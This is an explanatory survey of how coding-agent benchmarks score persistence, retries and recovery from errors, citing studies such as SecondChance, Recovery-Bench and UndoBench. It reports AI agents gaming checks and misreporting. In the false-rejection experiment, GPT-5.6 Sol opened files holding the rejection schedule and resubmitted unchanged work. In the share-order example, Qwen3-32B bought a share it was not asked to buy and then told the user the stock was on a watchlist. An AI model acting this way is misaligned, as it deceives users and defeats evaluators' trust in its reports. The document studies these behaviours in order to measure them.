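All of this depends on not telling the agent how it did. A user with a threshold of 0.3 might be satisfied with the result of request 3, while one with a threshold of 0.9 would complain. If the agent learned of the complaint, it might fix the problem during request 4. The two users would then get different applications from request 4 onwards, and the benchmark would need a separate run for each threshold. For the same reason, the requests have to be fixed in advance.

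Fable 5 and Kimi K3 had the highest Grades, but the 0.010 difference between them is too small to rank one above the other. The table also gives Q(0), the average accuracy over all requests, and Q(1), the score for a user who leaves after the first imperfect request.

| Agent | Grade | Q(0) | Q(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.694 | 0.897 | 0.208 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.684 | 0.854 | 0.164 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.622 | 0.848 | 0.133 |
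| Opus 4.8 | 0.608 | 0.859 | 0.132 |
| Qwen3.8 2.4T-A95B | 0.503 | 0.774 | 0.173 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.377 | 0.673 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.277 | 0.708 | 0.069 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 0.162 | 0.474 | 0.046 |

GPT-5.6 Luna has a higher average accuracy than Haiku 4.5 but a much lower Grade, so its bad results must come earlier or be worse. Either would drive more users away before the later requests.

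Qwen3.8 moves the other way, ranking ninth of the 14 by Grade and second by Q(1). Nukrai and colleagues present this as a sign that rankings can depend heavily on assuming a user who accepts no flaws. The example is weaker than it looks, because Qwen3.8 leads Kimi K3 by only 0.009 on Q(1), or less than a tenth of one request per application, and each ran only once. Q(1) scores are also so low that they depend mostly on the first two or three requests.

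### One trial under five rules

Take a trial with five requests and accuracies of 1.0, 0.8, 0.4, 1.0 and 0.9. The score could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.82:

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Binary fail-stop | Only request 1 counts: 1/5 | 0.20 |
| Independent binary | Requests 1 and 4 are perfect: 2/5 | 0.40 |
| Q(1) | (1.0 + 0.8)/5 | 0.36 |
| Q(0) | (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 1.0 + 0.9)/5 | 0.82 |
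| Grade | Average of Q(t) over all thresholds | 0.576 |

To get the Grade, divide the users into three groups. Those with thresholds up to 0.4 never leave, so their Q is 0.82. Those between 0.4 and 0.8 accept the second request but leave after the third, so their Q is (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.4)/5 = 0.44. Anyone stricter leaves after the second request, and their Q is 0.36. The groups cover 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 of the range, which gives

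Grade = 0.4 × 0.82 + 0.4 × 0.44 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.576

The shorter formula gives the same result: (1.0 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 1.0 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4)/5. Survival for this trial is 3.0 requests.

Q(1) and binary fail-stop end at the same point but score the request that caused the stop differently. Binary fail-stop gives the second request nothing, while Q(1) gives it 0.8 because the user received that work before deciding to leave. This adds 0.8/5 = 0.16 to the score. The difference is always less than one request's worth of credit, but it can be most of the score when an agent rarely gets past the second request. Fable 5's Q(1) of 0.208 is about two requests' worth. If the request that ended the run typically scored about 0.8, Fable 5's binary fail-stop score would be about 0.13. Nukrai and colleagues call Q(1) the "fail-stop score", so anyone comparing it with results from EvoCode-Bench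 should first remove the partial credit.

Independent binary scores also have to be interpreted carefully. In this trial, the agent scored perfectly on the fourth request after scoring only 0.4 on the third. EvoWeb repeats only one older test per request, so most of the third request's problems could still be there. With a cumulative verifier, the perfect score would mean that the agent had repaired everything.

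### Should every threshold count equally?

The Grade gives the same weight to every threshold from 0 to 1. If the thresholds stand for real users, a tenth of them would keep working with an agent whose features failed more than 90% of their tests. Few people are likely to be that patient. In the example, the most tolerant 40% of users contribute 0.328 of the 0.576 Grade. If thresholds were spread evenly between 0.6 and 1 instead, the Grade would fall to 0.40.

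Nukrai and colleagues call the equal weighting "an aggregation convention" and don't present it as a fact about users. They also point out that Q(t) never rises as t increases, so every weighting gives a score between Q(1) and Q(0). That range is wide, running from 0.208 to 0.897 for Fable 5. Fable 5 comes first at both ends and by Grade, so its lead over the other models doesn't depend much on the weighting, but its score does.

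Data on when people give up on a coding agent would give a better weighting, and a company that runs such an agent could probably collect it. Without that data, a designer should publish the whole curve of Q(t) and let readers choose the range that fits their users, so that a hospital and someone building a personal website don't have to use the same average. The threshold also treats all tests as equally important, although a broken checkout harms a shop more than a heading in the wrong colour.

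Even if few people are so patient, including tolerant users is useful because the browser agent makes mistakes, and a strict threshold magnifies them. In a check of 300 test runs, human reviewers judged that 212 deserved full marks, and the browser agent had marked down 8 of those, or about 4%. At that rate, with five tests per request, it would wrongly mark down about one perfect request in six. If these errors were independent, an agent that made no mistakes would get perfect scores on all ten requests only about 15% of the time. Its Q(1) would be a little under 0.5, but its Grade would still be close to 0.9, because losing a mark on one test drives away only the strictest users.

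The Grade is still sensitive to errors near the start. If the first of ten requests scores 0.5 and the rest are perfect, the Grade is 0.50, but it is 0.95 if the only imperfect score is a 0.5 on the last request. Nukrai and colleagues acknowledge that this makes an early mistake by the browser agent more damaging. The same is true of fail-stop scoring, so a designer who uses either rule should spend more effort checking the tests for the first few requests.

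The model also assumes an odd user, who tests every feature accurately, decides whether the result is good enough, and then either leaves or sends the next request without mentioning anything that went wrong. Q(0) is the better measure for users who don't check the work, since they never leave. Users who notice a broken feature and want to continue will usually ask the agent to fix it.

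## Allowing a repair attempt before the trial ends

A benchmark can let the agent retry a failed round before the trial ends or moves on, much as a user might ask for a fix. Suppose the agent leaves dpipe's old sidecar files in place in round 5. The harness sends the round back, the agent deletes the files, and the tests pass. The agent then passes rounds 6 to 9 on the first try but fails both round 10 and its retry, which ends the trial.

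Plain fail-stop scoring gives this agent 4/15, or 0.27. With one retry and full credit for the repaired round, it gets 9/15, or 0.60. With half credit, it gets 0.57. Most of the increase comes from rounds 6 to 9, which the agent could attempt only because the trial continued, so the credit for round 5 makes little difference. The number of retries and the amount the agent learns about its failure affect the score much more.

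### Two scores from one run

Web-Bench allows one retry at each of a project's 20 tasks, and Xu and colleagues get two scores from each run. Pass@1 counts the tasks completed before the first failure, so it is an ordinary fail-stop score. Pass@2 counts every task completed before a retry fails. In their example, a model first fails at task 6, repairs it, and carries on until it fails task 16 twice. Its pass@1 is 5/20, or 25%, and its pass@2 is 15/20, or 75%. (In most other benchmarks, pass@2 means that at least one of two independent attempts succeeded.)

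The two scores can rank models differently. In results from spring 2025, GPT-4.1 beat DeepSeek-R1 on pass@1, 21.1% to 14.5%, but was slightly behind on pass@2, 25.1% to 26.2%. That one-point difference means little, because each score is the best of five runs and both models are now far behind the best models. But DeepSeek-R1 clearly gained more from the retry.

The gap between the scores includes both the tasks a model repaired and those it completed afterwards, so it doesn't show how many it repaired. In the example above, the gap is ten tasks, but the model may have repaired only one of them.

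In *WatchPoint*, Yang, Yang and Liu (2026) add a *per-task recovery rate*, the share of retried tasks that pass on the second attempt. They use it to test richer feedback on Web-Bench. When a task fails, a language model writes short scripts that inspect the running page and the project's files. The coding agent receives the scripts' raw output along with the test errors. For example, it might learn that a layout setting is `wrap` when the test requires `wrap-reverse`.

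With this feedback, an agent using MiniMax M2.7 recovered 38 of 66 retried tasks (57.6%), compared with 45.1% when it saw only the test errors. Pass@2 rose by much less, from 26.6% to 28.1%. One reason is that the stopping rule magnifies chance differences between runs. An agent that fails task 3 in one run and passes it in another can gain or lose 17 later tasks. In the projects where the researchers had switched off the extra feedback, the recovery rate was 46% in both runs, but pass@2 still fell by 3 points, with one project dropping from 50% to 0%.

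Yang and colleagues estimate that chance alone can move pass@2 by about 6 points, so the recovery rate is the better measure of feedback. But with only 66 retried tasks, the recovery rate has a wide 95% interval, from about 46% to 69%. The interval around the 45.1% figure is also wide.

Feedback can also do harm. In an earlier version, a second language model interpreted the observations before passing them on. It falsely told the coding agent that a calculator project was showing a blog page and that the server had failed. The agent abandoned nearly correct code and spent more than 40 steps looking for the nonexistent fault. The researchers then removed the interpretation step.

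### How much to tell the agent

Sobal and colleagues measured the effect of feedback in StaminaBench's much longer trials. The table gives the average number of rounds two models passed in the OpenCode tool layer.

| Setting | GLM-5 | Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| No retry | 4.5 rounds | 1.1 rounds |
| Two retries, agent learns only that tests failed | 10.7 | 2.8 |
| Two retries, agent sees each failed check | 57.0 | 39.4 |

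Without retries, the best combination of model and tool layer lasted 6.2 rounds on average. Two retries with detailed feedback improved every combination. A detailed message might explain that the server accepted an empty value for a certain field and should have rejected it.

These gains look larger than the change in the agent's ability to repair its work. If GLM-5 has the same chance of failing in every round, an average of 4.5 rounds implies that it fails about 18% of them on the first try. With the bare message it lasts 10.7 rounds, which implies that 8.5% of rounds still fail after the retries and that it repairs about half of its failures. With detailed messages it lasts 57 rounds, which implies that about 1.2% still fail and that it repairs roughly 93%. Replacing the bare message with detailed ones therefore makes the score about five times as high while less than doubling the repair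 rate.

Detailed messages also reveal what the hidden tests check. If a test requires an error message that the request didn't specify, the agent will probably fail at first, then pass once it sees the expected wording. This keeps a faulty test from ending the trial, but the agent gets credit for a repair even though its first answer was reasonable. Sobal and colleagues point out that users can rarely give such detailed feedback. A message closer to "it doesn't work" would probably be a better test of how an agent would do with an ordinary user.

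### How many retries to allow

Sobal and colleagues allowed agents up to ten retries. The stronger models made most of their gains in the first few, then levelled off. When more retries were allowed, more of the failures had little to do with coding. Some agents got stuck in loops, and others shut down their own process while trying to restart the server. The score then depends partly on how well the tool layer handles a long session.

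More attempts don't always help even when the feedback is precise. One small model invented a rule that a pet's activity had to be "walk", "play", "feed" or "groom". The test output showed that the server was rejecting valid data because of this rule, but the model kept it through all 11 attempts.

Cuadron and Gupta compared repeated rejections with naming the failed tests. They took several hundred silent misses from each of two models and continued the conversation in which each miss had happened:

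| Share of misses repaired | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| One bare rejection | 30% | 30% |
| Up to four bare rejections | 48% | 53% |
| Up to eight bare rejections | 54% | 59% |
| One rejection that names the failed tests | 46% | 47% |

Naming the tests once worked about as well as three rejections without test names. After the fourth rejection, no round added more than about 2 points. The extra rounds also took many model calls, since agents typically made fewer than 20 on a miss they repaired and more than 70 on one they never repaired. One retry with the test names, or up to four without them, seems a sensible limit.

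### One message after every failure

Cuadron and Gupta also tested how much a bare rejection helps over a whole chain of 20 requests. Their first experiment closely resembles fail-stop scoring with one retry. For every first attempt that had failed, they restored the project and conversation to the point of failure and told the agent only that verification had failed. The chain continued under the same rule if the agent repaired the request, and ended otherwise.

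| Agent | Chains finished without repair | Chains finished with one repair per failure | Misses repaired after one message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.7% | 77.5% | 45% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.1% | 68.2% | 45% |
| Kimi K3 | 48.2% | 56.1% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.9% | 59.3% | 30% |
| GLM-5.2 | 27.9% | 41.4% | 37% |

(The last column comes from a separate test in which each miss got one message.)

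Resuming the failed attempts avoids the chance differences between runs that were a problem for Yang and colleagues. Both completion rates include the same first attempts, so the whole gain comes from work done after a failure. Resuming also takes less compute than running every chain again.

GPT-5.6 Sol overtakes Kimi K3 in the table, but this may not be a real reversal. Eighteen of Kimi K3's resumed chains reached a 12-hour limit while still passing, and the researchers counted them as failures. If all 18 had finished, Kimi K3 would have scored 62.5%.

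Agents did about as well on the next request after a successful repair as after an ordinary pass. Depending on the model, they failed the next request 3–12% of the time after a successful repair, 4–17% after an ordinary pass, and 23–31% after a failed repair. Some of the difference between successful and failed repairs may be because successful repairs tend to involve easier requests in easier parts of a project. But there is no sign in these figures that a successful repair leaves hidden damage that makes the next request harder.

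The second experiment used BOBA-Bench's normal rules, with a new conversation for each request and no early stop. If any hidden test from the chain was failing after one of the first 19 requests, the agent got one repair round before the next request. That round also started a new conversation, containing only the latest specification and a rejection with no details.

With a repair attempt allowed, the share of chains that ended with a valid project rose from 51% to 59% on average across ten models. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 Sol to 22 points for GLM-5.3, and was clearly larger than chance for seven models. The share of chains in which the agent broke a working test at some point also rose by 3–9 points, but that increase was clearly larger than chance for only four models. Cuadron and Gupta attribute these regressions to the new conversation, in which the agent has to relearn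 how the code works before it can fix it.

The wording of the message may have contributed. If a test from request 3 is still failing after request 7, the agent receives the specification for request 7 and a message that the project doesn't satisfy it, even if the agent implemented request 7 correctly. That could easily lead the agent to change the wrong code. A designer who wants to send a bare rejection should at least identify the request whose test failed.

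Repair also seems to work better in the original conversation than in a new one. When the message named the failed tests, GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 46% of its misses in the original conversation and 28% in a new one, and Kimi K3 repaired 47% and 33%. The two experiments used different sets of misses, so the conversation may not explain the whole difference.

Naming the tests also helped in new conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 45% of its misses with the names and 17% without them. However, it also made a passing test fail in 12% of rounds with the names, compared with 7% of rounds without them, because it changed more code. The harness should therefore run the full cumulative verifier after a repair, not just the tests that originally failed.

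### When the rejection is wrong

A retry policy also sends some correct work back, because tests sometimes reject correct work. To measure the harm, Cuadron and Gupta randomly rejected some correct submissions on 100 chains, while still reporting every real failure. The agent stayed in one conversation, and a chain ended if the project failed after a repair round.

| Chains finished | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
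|---|---|---|
| No messages | 49% | 44% |
| Real failures only | 64% | 60% |
| Also 1 in 10 correct submissions rejected | 64% | 58% |
| Also half of correct submissions rejected | 53% | 47% |

Each false alarm did little harm. The agents usually changed something, but their work still passed about 98% of the time. The harm added up over 20 requests, however, and when half of the correct submissions were sent back, agents used about a third of all model calls responding to false alarms. False alarms were more dangerous in a new conversation, where agents broke a working test in 4–11% of cases when one in ten correct submissions was sent back.

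The same paper shows why a designer shouldn't replace the tests with a model that reviews the code. Three OpenAI models rejected 41–58% of correct implementations, which is close to the worst case in the table. The other seven models accepted 77–95% of incorrect implementations, so the agent would seldom be told about its mistakes.

Overly strict tests are worse than these random false alarms. In the experiment, an agent that left its correct work alone after a false alarm passed the next check, but an overly strict test would reject the same work again and end the trial. Random failures are also easier to handle, because the harness can rerun a failed test before it contacts the agent. Without the rerun, a slow server could produce a "failure" that the agent then appears to repair.

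The agent also mustn't be able to see which rejections are false. In the first version of this experiment, the harness stored the schedule of false rejections in files the agent could read. GPT-5.6 Sol opened at least one of these files in 13–19% of attempts, and sometimes resubmitted its work unchanged. The researchers moved the files and ran the experiment again.

### Keeping persistence and repair apart

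Shen and colleagues want to keep recovery out of the persistence score, and a score that allows retries does mix the two. If an agent fails a share h of rounds at the first try and repairs a share q of those failures, its chance of ending the trial in any round is

h × (1 − q)

Two hypothetical agents attempt a ten-round task with one retry per round. Agent A fails 10% of rounds on the first try and repairs 20% of those failures. Agent B fails 15% and repairs 60%. Repairing a round does not change the chance of failing later rounds, which is roughly what Cuadron and Gupta found.

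| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failing a round at the first try | 10% | 15% |
| Share of failures repaired | 20% | 60% |
| Chance that a round ends the trial | 8% | 6% |
| Score without repair | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Chance of finishing without repair | 35% | 20% |
| Score with one repair per round | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Chance of finishing with one repair per round | 43% | 54% |

Agent A is the better choice for someone who won't check the work, and Agent B for someone who already runs good tests after every change and can pass the results back to the agent. If a benchmark publishes only one of the two scores, one of these groups will choose the wrong agent.

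Something similar happened in BOBA-Bench. Without messages, GPT-6 Astra finished 51% of chains in its first attempts and GLM-5.3 finished 46%, a gap small enough to be chance. With one message after each failure, GLM-5.3 finished 69% and GPT-6 Astra finished 54%. In StaminaBench's Mini-SWE tool layer, GLM-5 lasted 6.2 rounds without retries and Qwen3.5-122B lasted 3.2. With two retries, Qwen3.5-122B lasted 33.1 rounds and GLM-5 lasted 15.1, but the scores varied so much between trials that this second difference could be chance.

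Publishing two scores answers the objection better than forbidding retries, since the harness can still calculate the fail-stop score from the first tries. The designer should not announce the retry in advance, because an agent told about a second chance might check its first submission less carefully.

A benchmark that allows repair should therefore report the fail-stop score from first tries, the score after repair, and how many failures the agent retried and how many it repaired. It should also state the retry limit and the exact retry message, because GLM-5's result with two retries was 10.7 rounds with one message and 57 with another.

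Repair rates are hard to compare across agents because each agent retries only the requests it failed. GLM-5.2 repaired 37% of its misses and Kimi K3 repaired 29%, but GLM-5.2 finished far fewer chains without help. GLM-5.2's misses therefore probably included more easy requests, which would raise its repair rate even if Kimi K3 were just as good at fixing the same mistake.

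## Testing recovery from saved failures

A strong agent's failures are mostly hard ones, so repair rates from agents' own trials can make the better of two agents at repair look worse. Suppose agent A repairs 90% of its easy failures and 40% of its hard ones, while agent B repairs 80% and 30%. A is better at both kinds, but if nine in ten of A's failures are hard and only four in ten of B's are, A repairs 45% of its failures overall and B repairs 60%. The agents also fail at different points, so A may be repairing a large program in round 12 while B is repairing a small one in round 2.

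Records of agents' own trials can show how repairs go wrong. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, attributes 39% of all wasted execution to agents that repeatedly fixed the wrong cause. But to rank agents by how well they recover, a designer has to give them all the same error, which means saving the state just after the error occurs and starting every agent from there.

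*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested recovery from saved failures in November 2026, using 129 errors and 12 models. It calls each saved error a "checkpoint", a word that some of the coding benchmarks use for a round.

### Building the test

The errors can come from agents' own work, or the designer can inject them. Dokme and colleagues used natural errors. They had ten open-weight models attempt 487 tasks in three existing test environments:

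- In τ²-bench, the agent serves a simulated customer of a phone company or a bank and has to follow the company's rules.
- In BFCL, it carries out a scripted series of requests, such as managing a share account, by calling tools.
- In AppWorld, it works with simulated personal apps, including one that makes payments.

A program then searched all 4,568 runs for changes that differed from the reference solution, and flagged 1,886. It searched successful runs too, because an agent can pass the final check after doing something it shouldn't have.

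A difference from the reference isn't always an error, since the agent may have found another valid route. An AI model picked out the doubtful cases for individual review. Of the final 129 checkpoints, 27 were reviewed this way. The other 102 went through only the two automatic steps, so a few of them may not be real errors. In a fail-stop benchmark, the designer would start from a failed test and check that the test hadn't rejected correct work.

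Next, the designer has to restore the state exactly. Graviet and Shah (2026), in *Returning to Development States*, tested this on a task where some of the progress was stored in a database outside the code repository. New agents that started from a full copy of the machine solved the task in 4 of 5 attempts. Agents that got only the saved changes to the source files solved it in 0 of 5, the same as agents that started from nothing.

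Dokme and colleagues compare each restored checkpoint with the recording before letting the model act. They dropped 15 τ²-bench candidates that didn't match. *PAUSE* (2026) describes a similar check on the restored conversation and repository.

The designer also needs to know whether anyone could fix the error. Before testing any model, Dokme and colleagues gave each checkpoint one of three labels:

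- **Demonstrated** (57 checkpoints): they ran a series of permitted actions that corrected the error.
- **Proven impossible** (15): the environment's own code shows that no available action can correct it.
- **Unknown** (57): they established neither.

Without these labels, a zero could mean that the agent missed a fix or that there was none to find.

The agent's instructions matter as well. Every model in SecondChance faces each checkpoint at four levels of help:

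| Level | What the agent learns about the error |
|---|---|
| Unaided | Nothing beyond the conversation so far |
| Notified | An earlier action was a mistake |
| Localized | Which action it was |
| Plan-assisted | What the action changed, a tested way to undo it if there is one, and when to involve the user |

The unaided level also tests whether the agent notices the error, while the plan-assisted level mostly tests whether it can carry out a repair and finish the job.

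Finally, the designer scores several outcomes separately. Suppose the saved state is dpipe after the failed round 5, with the old sidecar files still there, and each agent receives the round 6 request:

| Score | What to check in dpipe |
|---|---|
| Correction | The old sidecar files are gone at the end |
| Task success | The new round 6 command works |
| Side effects | The repair didn't damage the manifest or the user's data |
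| Disclosure | The agent told the user that round 5 was wrong |
| Durability | No later edit brought the files back |
| Cost | Model calls and tokens used after the restart |

Dokme and colleagues report these separately and also count *complete recoveries*, in which the agent corrects the error, does no damage to protected data and finishes the task. If there is a user, the agent must also tell them about the error, meet their goal, follow the company's rules and make no false claims.

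### A share order that nobody can delete

One BFCL checkpoint comes from a run by the model Qwen3-32B. The user asked the agent to add Zeta Corp's stock to a watchlist, but the agent had no watchlist function at that point. It placed an order to buy one share instead, then told the user that the stock was on the watchlist.

When an agent resumes from this checkpoint, the order is already in the trading system and the agent has the conversation up to the mistake. The error counts as corrected only if the order book and its counter return to their original values. The trading system can mark an order as cancelled but can't remove it, and the counter only goes up, so the agent can't correct the error.

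At the notified level, the agent reads that "an earlier action taken in this conversation was a mistake". At the next level, it also learns that the mistake was the call that placed the order. The plan for an error like this includes an explanation that the old state cannot be restored, followed by steps to limit the damage, tell the user and continue with the remaining work.

A real customer would probably be satisfied if the agent cancelled the order and admitted the mistake, but SecondChance would still count the error as uncorrected. "Proven impossible" here means that the agent cannot return to the exact earlier state, even if the harm can be undone. To give credit for limiting the damage, a designer would need a second target, such as a cancelled order and an informed user.

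Dokme and colleagues also examined 30 of the BFCL runs to find when the error became impossible to fix. In nine runs, it was impossible to fix as soon as the agent made it. In 14, it could still be fixed at the end of the run, and the other seven were unclear. When an error can't be fixed once it is made, the agent can only avoid it, for example by asking before it acts.

### What 12 models did with the same errors

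Ten open-weight models ran all 129 checkpoints at all four levels. GPT-6.1-sol and GPT-5.4-mini ran only the 75 from τ²-bench and BFCL, for a total of 5,760 runs across all the models. The table shows results for seven of the models.

| Model | Complete, unaided | Complete, notified | Complete, localized | Complete, with plan | Corrected, with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 16% | 15% | 16% | 27% | 43% |
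| Gemma-4-31B | 3% | 4% | 3% | 12% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 1% | 4% | 2% | 9% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 19% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1% | 2% | 2% | 4% | 12% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| All 12 models | 2% | 2% | 2% | 5% | 11% |

The best model recovered completely from only 16% of the errors by itself and 27% with a plan. These rates include errors that nobody can fix. The results on the 37 τ²-bench and BFCL checkpoints with a demonstrated fix are a fairer measure of how often GPT-6.1-sol misses a fix that exists. It completed 32% of them unaided and 54% with a plan.

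The figures also don't show the limit of what current AI can do. Most of the models are well behind the best, and GPT-6.1-sol ran with low reasoning effort. Its lead in the table is a little exaggerated because it wasn't run on AppWorld, where models with a plan completed only 3% of recoveries. On τ²-bench and BFCL alone, Gemma-4-31B completed 14% with a plan.

Telling models that there was an error, or where it was, barely helped. Together, the models corrected it in 28 of 1,437 runs without help, compared with 33 after a notice, 33 after learning the location and 151 with a plan. Cuadron and Gupta's agents repaired 29–45% of their misses after being told only that their work was rejected, but those were stronger models working on their own code. In τ²-bench, GPT-6.1-sol did improve with each extra piece of information. Its correction rate was 24% without help, 29% with a notice, 37% with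 the location and 42% with a plan.

An ordinary success score wouldn't show most of this. In AppWorld, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the original task's check left the error in place, and in some of these the user had still paid twice. Dokme and colleagues also ran 18 fixable τ²-bench checkpoints three times per model. Without help, GPT-5.5 passed the task check in 36 of 54 runs but corrected no errors, while GPT-6.1-sol passed in 50 and corrected 27.

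Recovery requires meeting the user's goal as well as correcting the error. With a plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of the 38 τ²-bench errors but completed no recoveries, because it never met the user's goal.

To find out how much of the difficulty came from the task itself, the researchers ran a control on 18 fixable BFCL checkpoints with the ten open-weight models:

| Starting point | Error corrected at the end | Task finished |
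|---|---|---|
| Original task, no error | – | 64 of 180 |
| Error present, no help | 4 of 180 | 3 of 180 |
| Error present, repair plan | 48 of 180 | 27 of 180 |
| Error present, plan with the exact tool calls | 74 of 180 | 33 of 180 |
| The harness has already fixed the error | 163 of 180 | 83 of 180 |

These models finished only about a third of the tasks from a clean start, so a low recovery rate partly reflects tasks they couldn't do anyway. But the error also matters, because they finished 83 tasks when the harness had fixed it and only 3 when it hadn't. Surprisingly, more than half the runs failed to correct the error when the plan listed the exact calls to make.

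In 20 of the runs where the harness had made the fix, the model undid it at some point. Models with a plan undid 13 of 84 of their own corrections in BFCL, but only 4 of 58 in τ²-bench and 1 of 26 in AppWorld. A designer who checks for correction only once, soon after the repair, will miss these reversals.

Disclosure of errors depends heavily on the model and the scoring rule. Without a plan, GPT-6.1-sol told the user about fixable τ²-bench errors in 74% of its runs, and no other model did so in more than 6%. With a plan, gpt-oss-20b admitted the error in 61% of runs but never corrected it.

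The main rule lets an agent fix the error first and tell the user afterwards. A stricter rule requires the agent to explain the error and get the user's agreement before fixing it. In the repeated runs, GPT-6.1-sol's complete recoveries at the localized level fall from 32 to 2 under the stricter rule, but with a plan they fall only from 44 to 43. The plan tells the agent to ask first, so much of its apparent benefit under the stricter rule comes from that reminder.

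The median run with a plan took 7 to 12 model calls on the fixable τ²-bench and BFCL errors, depending on the model. But dividing all of a model's calls, including those from failed attempts, by its number of complete recoveries gives 21 calls per recovery for GPT-6.1-sol and 415 for Llama-3.3-70B.

### Starting from another agent's failed attempt

Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes an earlier and simpler test. Letta, a company that builds long-running agents, had the weak model gpt-4o-mini attempt tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. It kept the failed attempts and had five stronger models try to finish the original tasks, starting from the machines as gpt-4o-mini had left them.

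The stronger models averaged 26.3% on the ordinary benchmark and 11.2% on the recovery version. Part of the drop could come from selection, because the recovery version leaves out every task that gpt-4o-mini could solve, but this probably explains only a little of it. If gpt-4o-mini had solved 5% of the tasks and the stronger models had all solved the same ones, they would still have averaged about 22% on the rest.

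The ranking also changed. Claude 4 Sonnet was first on the ordinary benchmark, with 34.8%, but third on recovery. GPT-5 scored only 20.2% on the ordinary benchmark but came first on recovery. The conference paper, *Recovery-Bench*, also reports that GPT-5 did much better in recovery than its ordinary results suggest. All of these models are now well behind the best, so the change in ranking matters more than which model came first.

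In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful version with newer models. They kept 198 states in which an agent had declared its work complete although the hidden tests still failed. Most came from DeepSWE, a set of repository tasks, and the rest from Terminal-Bench. The next agent received the original request and the existing work, with no hint that anything was wrong.

Each agent also attempted the same tasks from a clean start, which removes the selection problem in Letta's comparison. The five agents, including GPT-6-Sol and Kimi-K2.8-Preview, scored 20.6 to 53.5 points lower on the DeepSWE tasks when they inherited the failed work, and their ranking changed again.

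The inherited work was usually nearly right. The median DeepSWE state already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests, and just over half of the states had only one to three failing tests. But in 59–88% of the failed DeepSWE runs, depending on the agent, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. The agents passed most of those tests when they started from scratch. In one case, an agent reviewed the inherited changes, ran the project's own tests and submitted without editing a file.

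Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias, meaning that agents decide what is left to do based on the existing work, without checking that work against the request. The bias is especially clear in DeepSWE, where the earlier agent's changes are uncommitted. The new agent could discard them with a command or two and start over from the original code, but it keeps them, which lowers its score.

These results suggest a useful addition to fail-stop benchmarks. A designer could save the artefact from each failed round, give it to every agent with the same request and no warning, and compare the results with those from the same round started from a reference state.

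### Faults that the designer injects

Collecting natural errors takes a lot of work, and the designer can't choose which ones turn up. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) creates the fault deliberately. In one example, an agent renews a subscription. The payment service takes the money, but its reply gets lost, so the agent sees only a timeout. If the agent tries again, the customer may pay twice.

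Each test consists of two runs with the same settings, one normal and one with the fault. Let C be 1 if the normal run succeeds and F be 1 if the faulted run succeeds. The recovery rate counts only the pairs where the normal run succeeded:

recovery rate = (sum of C × F over all pairs) / (sum of C over all pairs)

In the main study, which used two small Llama models, the normal run succeeded in 2,406 of 2,880 pairs (83.5%). The faulted run also succeeded in 1,124 of those, a recovery rate of 46.7%. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 did worse with simple retries, completing about 79% of normal runs and recovering in about 21% of those cases.

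Counting only tasks the agent can do is a sensible way to separate recovery from general ability, and natural-error benchmarks could do the same. But it brings back some of the original comparison problem, because two agents may be able to do different tasks. Sah and colleagues therefore compared their two Llama models only on the ten workflows that both could complete often enough.

With simple retries, Gemini and GLM recovered 78% of the time when the fault came before the service had changed anything, since trying again was harmless, but only 21% of the time when the change had gone through and only the reply was missing. A designer who injects only one kind of fault could therefore conclude that the same agent recovers well or badly, depending on which fault they chose.

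Tool design mattered even more. Some payment services accept an idempotency key, a label that lets them recognise a repeated request and ignore it. When the researchers gave all 12 test workflows this protection, the recovery rate after a lost reply rose to 97%, although the models were no better at recovery. UndoBench therefore measures the whole system, including the tools and the software that repeats failed calls, and its scores are weak evidence of a model's judgement.

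A timeout is also a warning that something has gone wrong. Natural errors often come with no warning. For example, when an agent in τ²-bench turns on roaming for the wrong phone line, the tool returns a success message. Tests with injected faults mostly measure how an agent responds to warnings, but an agent working alone also has to notice mistakes that don't trigger one.

But an injected error can be silent too. A designer could take the dpipe reference state for round 5, put the old sidecar files back and save the result. The designer would know both the cause and the fix, and the agent would get no warning. The drawback is that designers may choose different mistakes from the ones agents make.

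### How many failures are past the point of no return?

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, report figures from 7.6% on a coding benchmark to 87.4% on a telecom one under the abbreviated heading "% recov." The 87.4% means nearly the opposite of what that heading could easily suggest, which is that an agent could recover from that share of telecom failures.

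The researchers took failed runs and cut each one off at successive points. At each cut, they applied the benchmark's own correct actions and checked whether these still reached the goal. The percentage is the share of failed runs with a point after which the correct actions no longer worked:

| Environment | Agent | Failed runs | Share with such a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | CoderForge-32B | 198 | 7.6% |
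| τ²-bench retail | GPT-4.1 | 60 | 63.3% |
| τ²-bench telecom | GPT-4.1 | 199 | 87.4% |

In the other 92.4% of coding failures, the benchmark's own repair would still have worked at every point tested. These failures were fixable in principle, but the figure doesn't measure how many an agent would have fixed.

The high telecom figure doesn't mean that 87.4% of those failures were permanent either. The benchmark's correct actions don't include steps for undoing an agent's mistakes. If the agent turned on roaming for the wrong line, taking those actions would leave it on and the goal unmet, even though another action could turn it off. Dokme and colleagues found working fixes for 17 of the 18 τ²-bench errors in which an agent had acted on the wrong line or account, so many of the telecom failures were probably fixable too.

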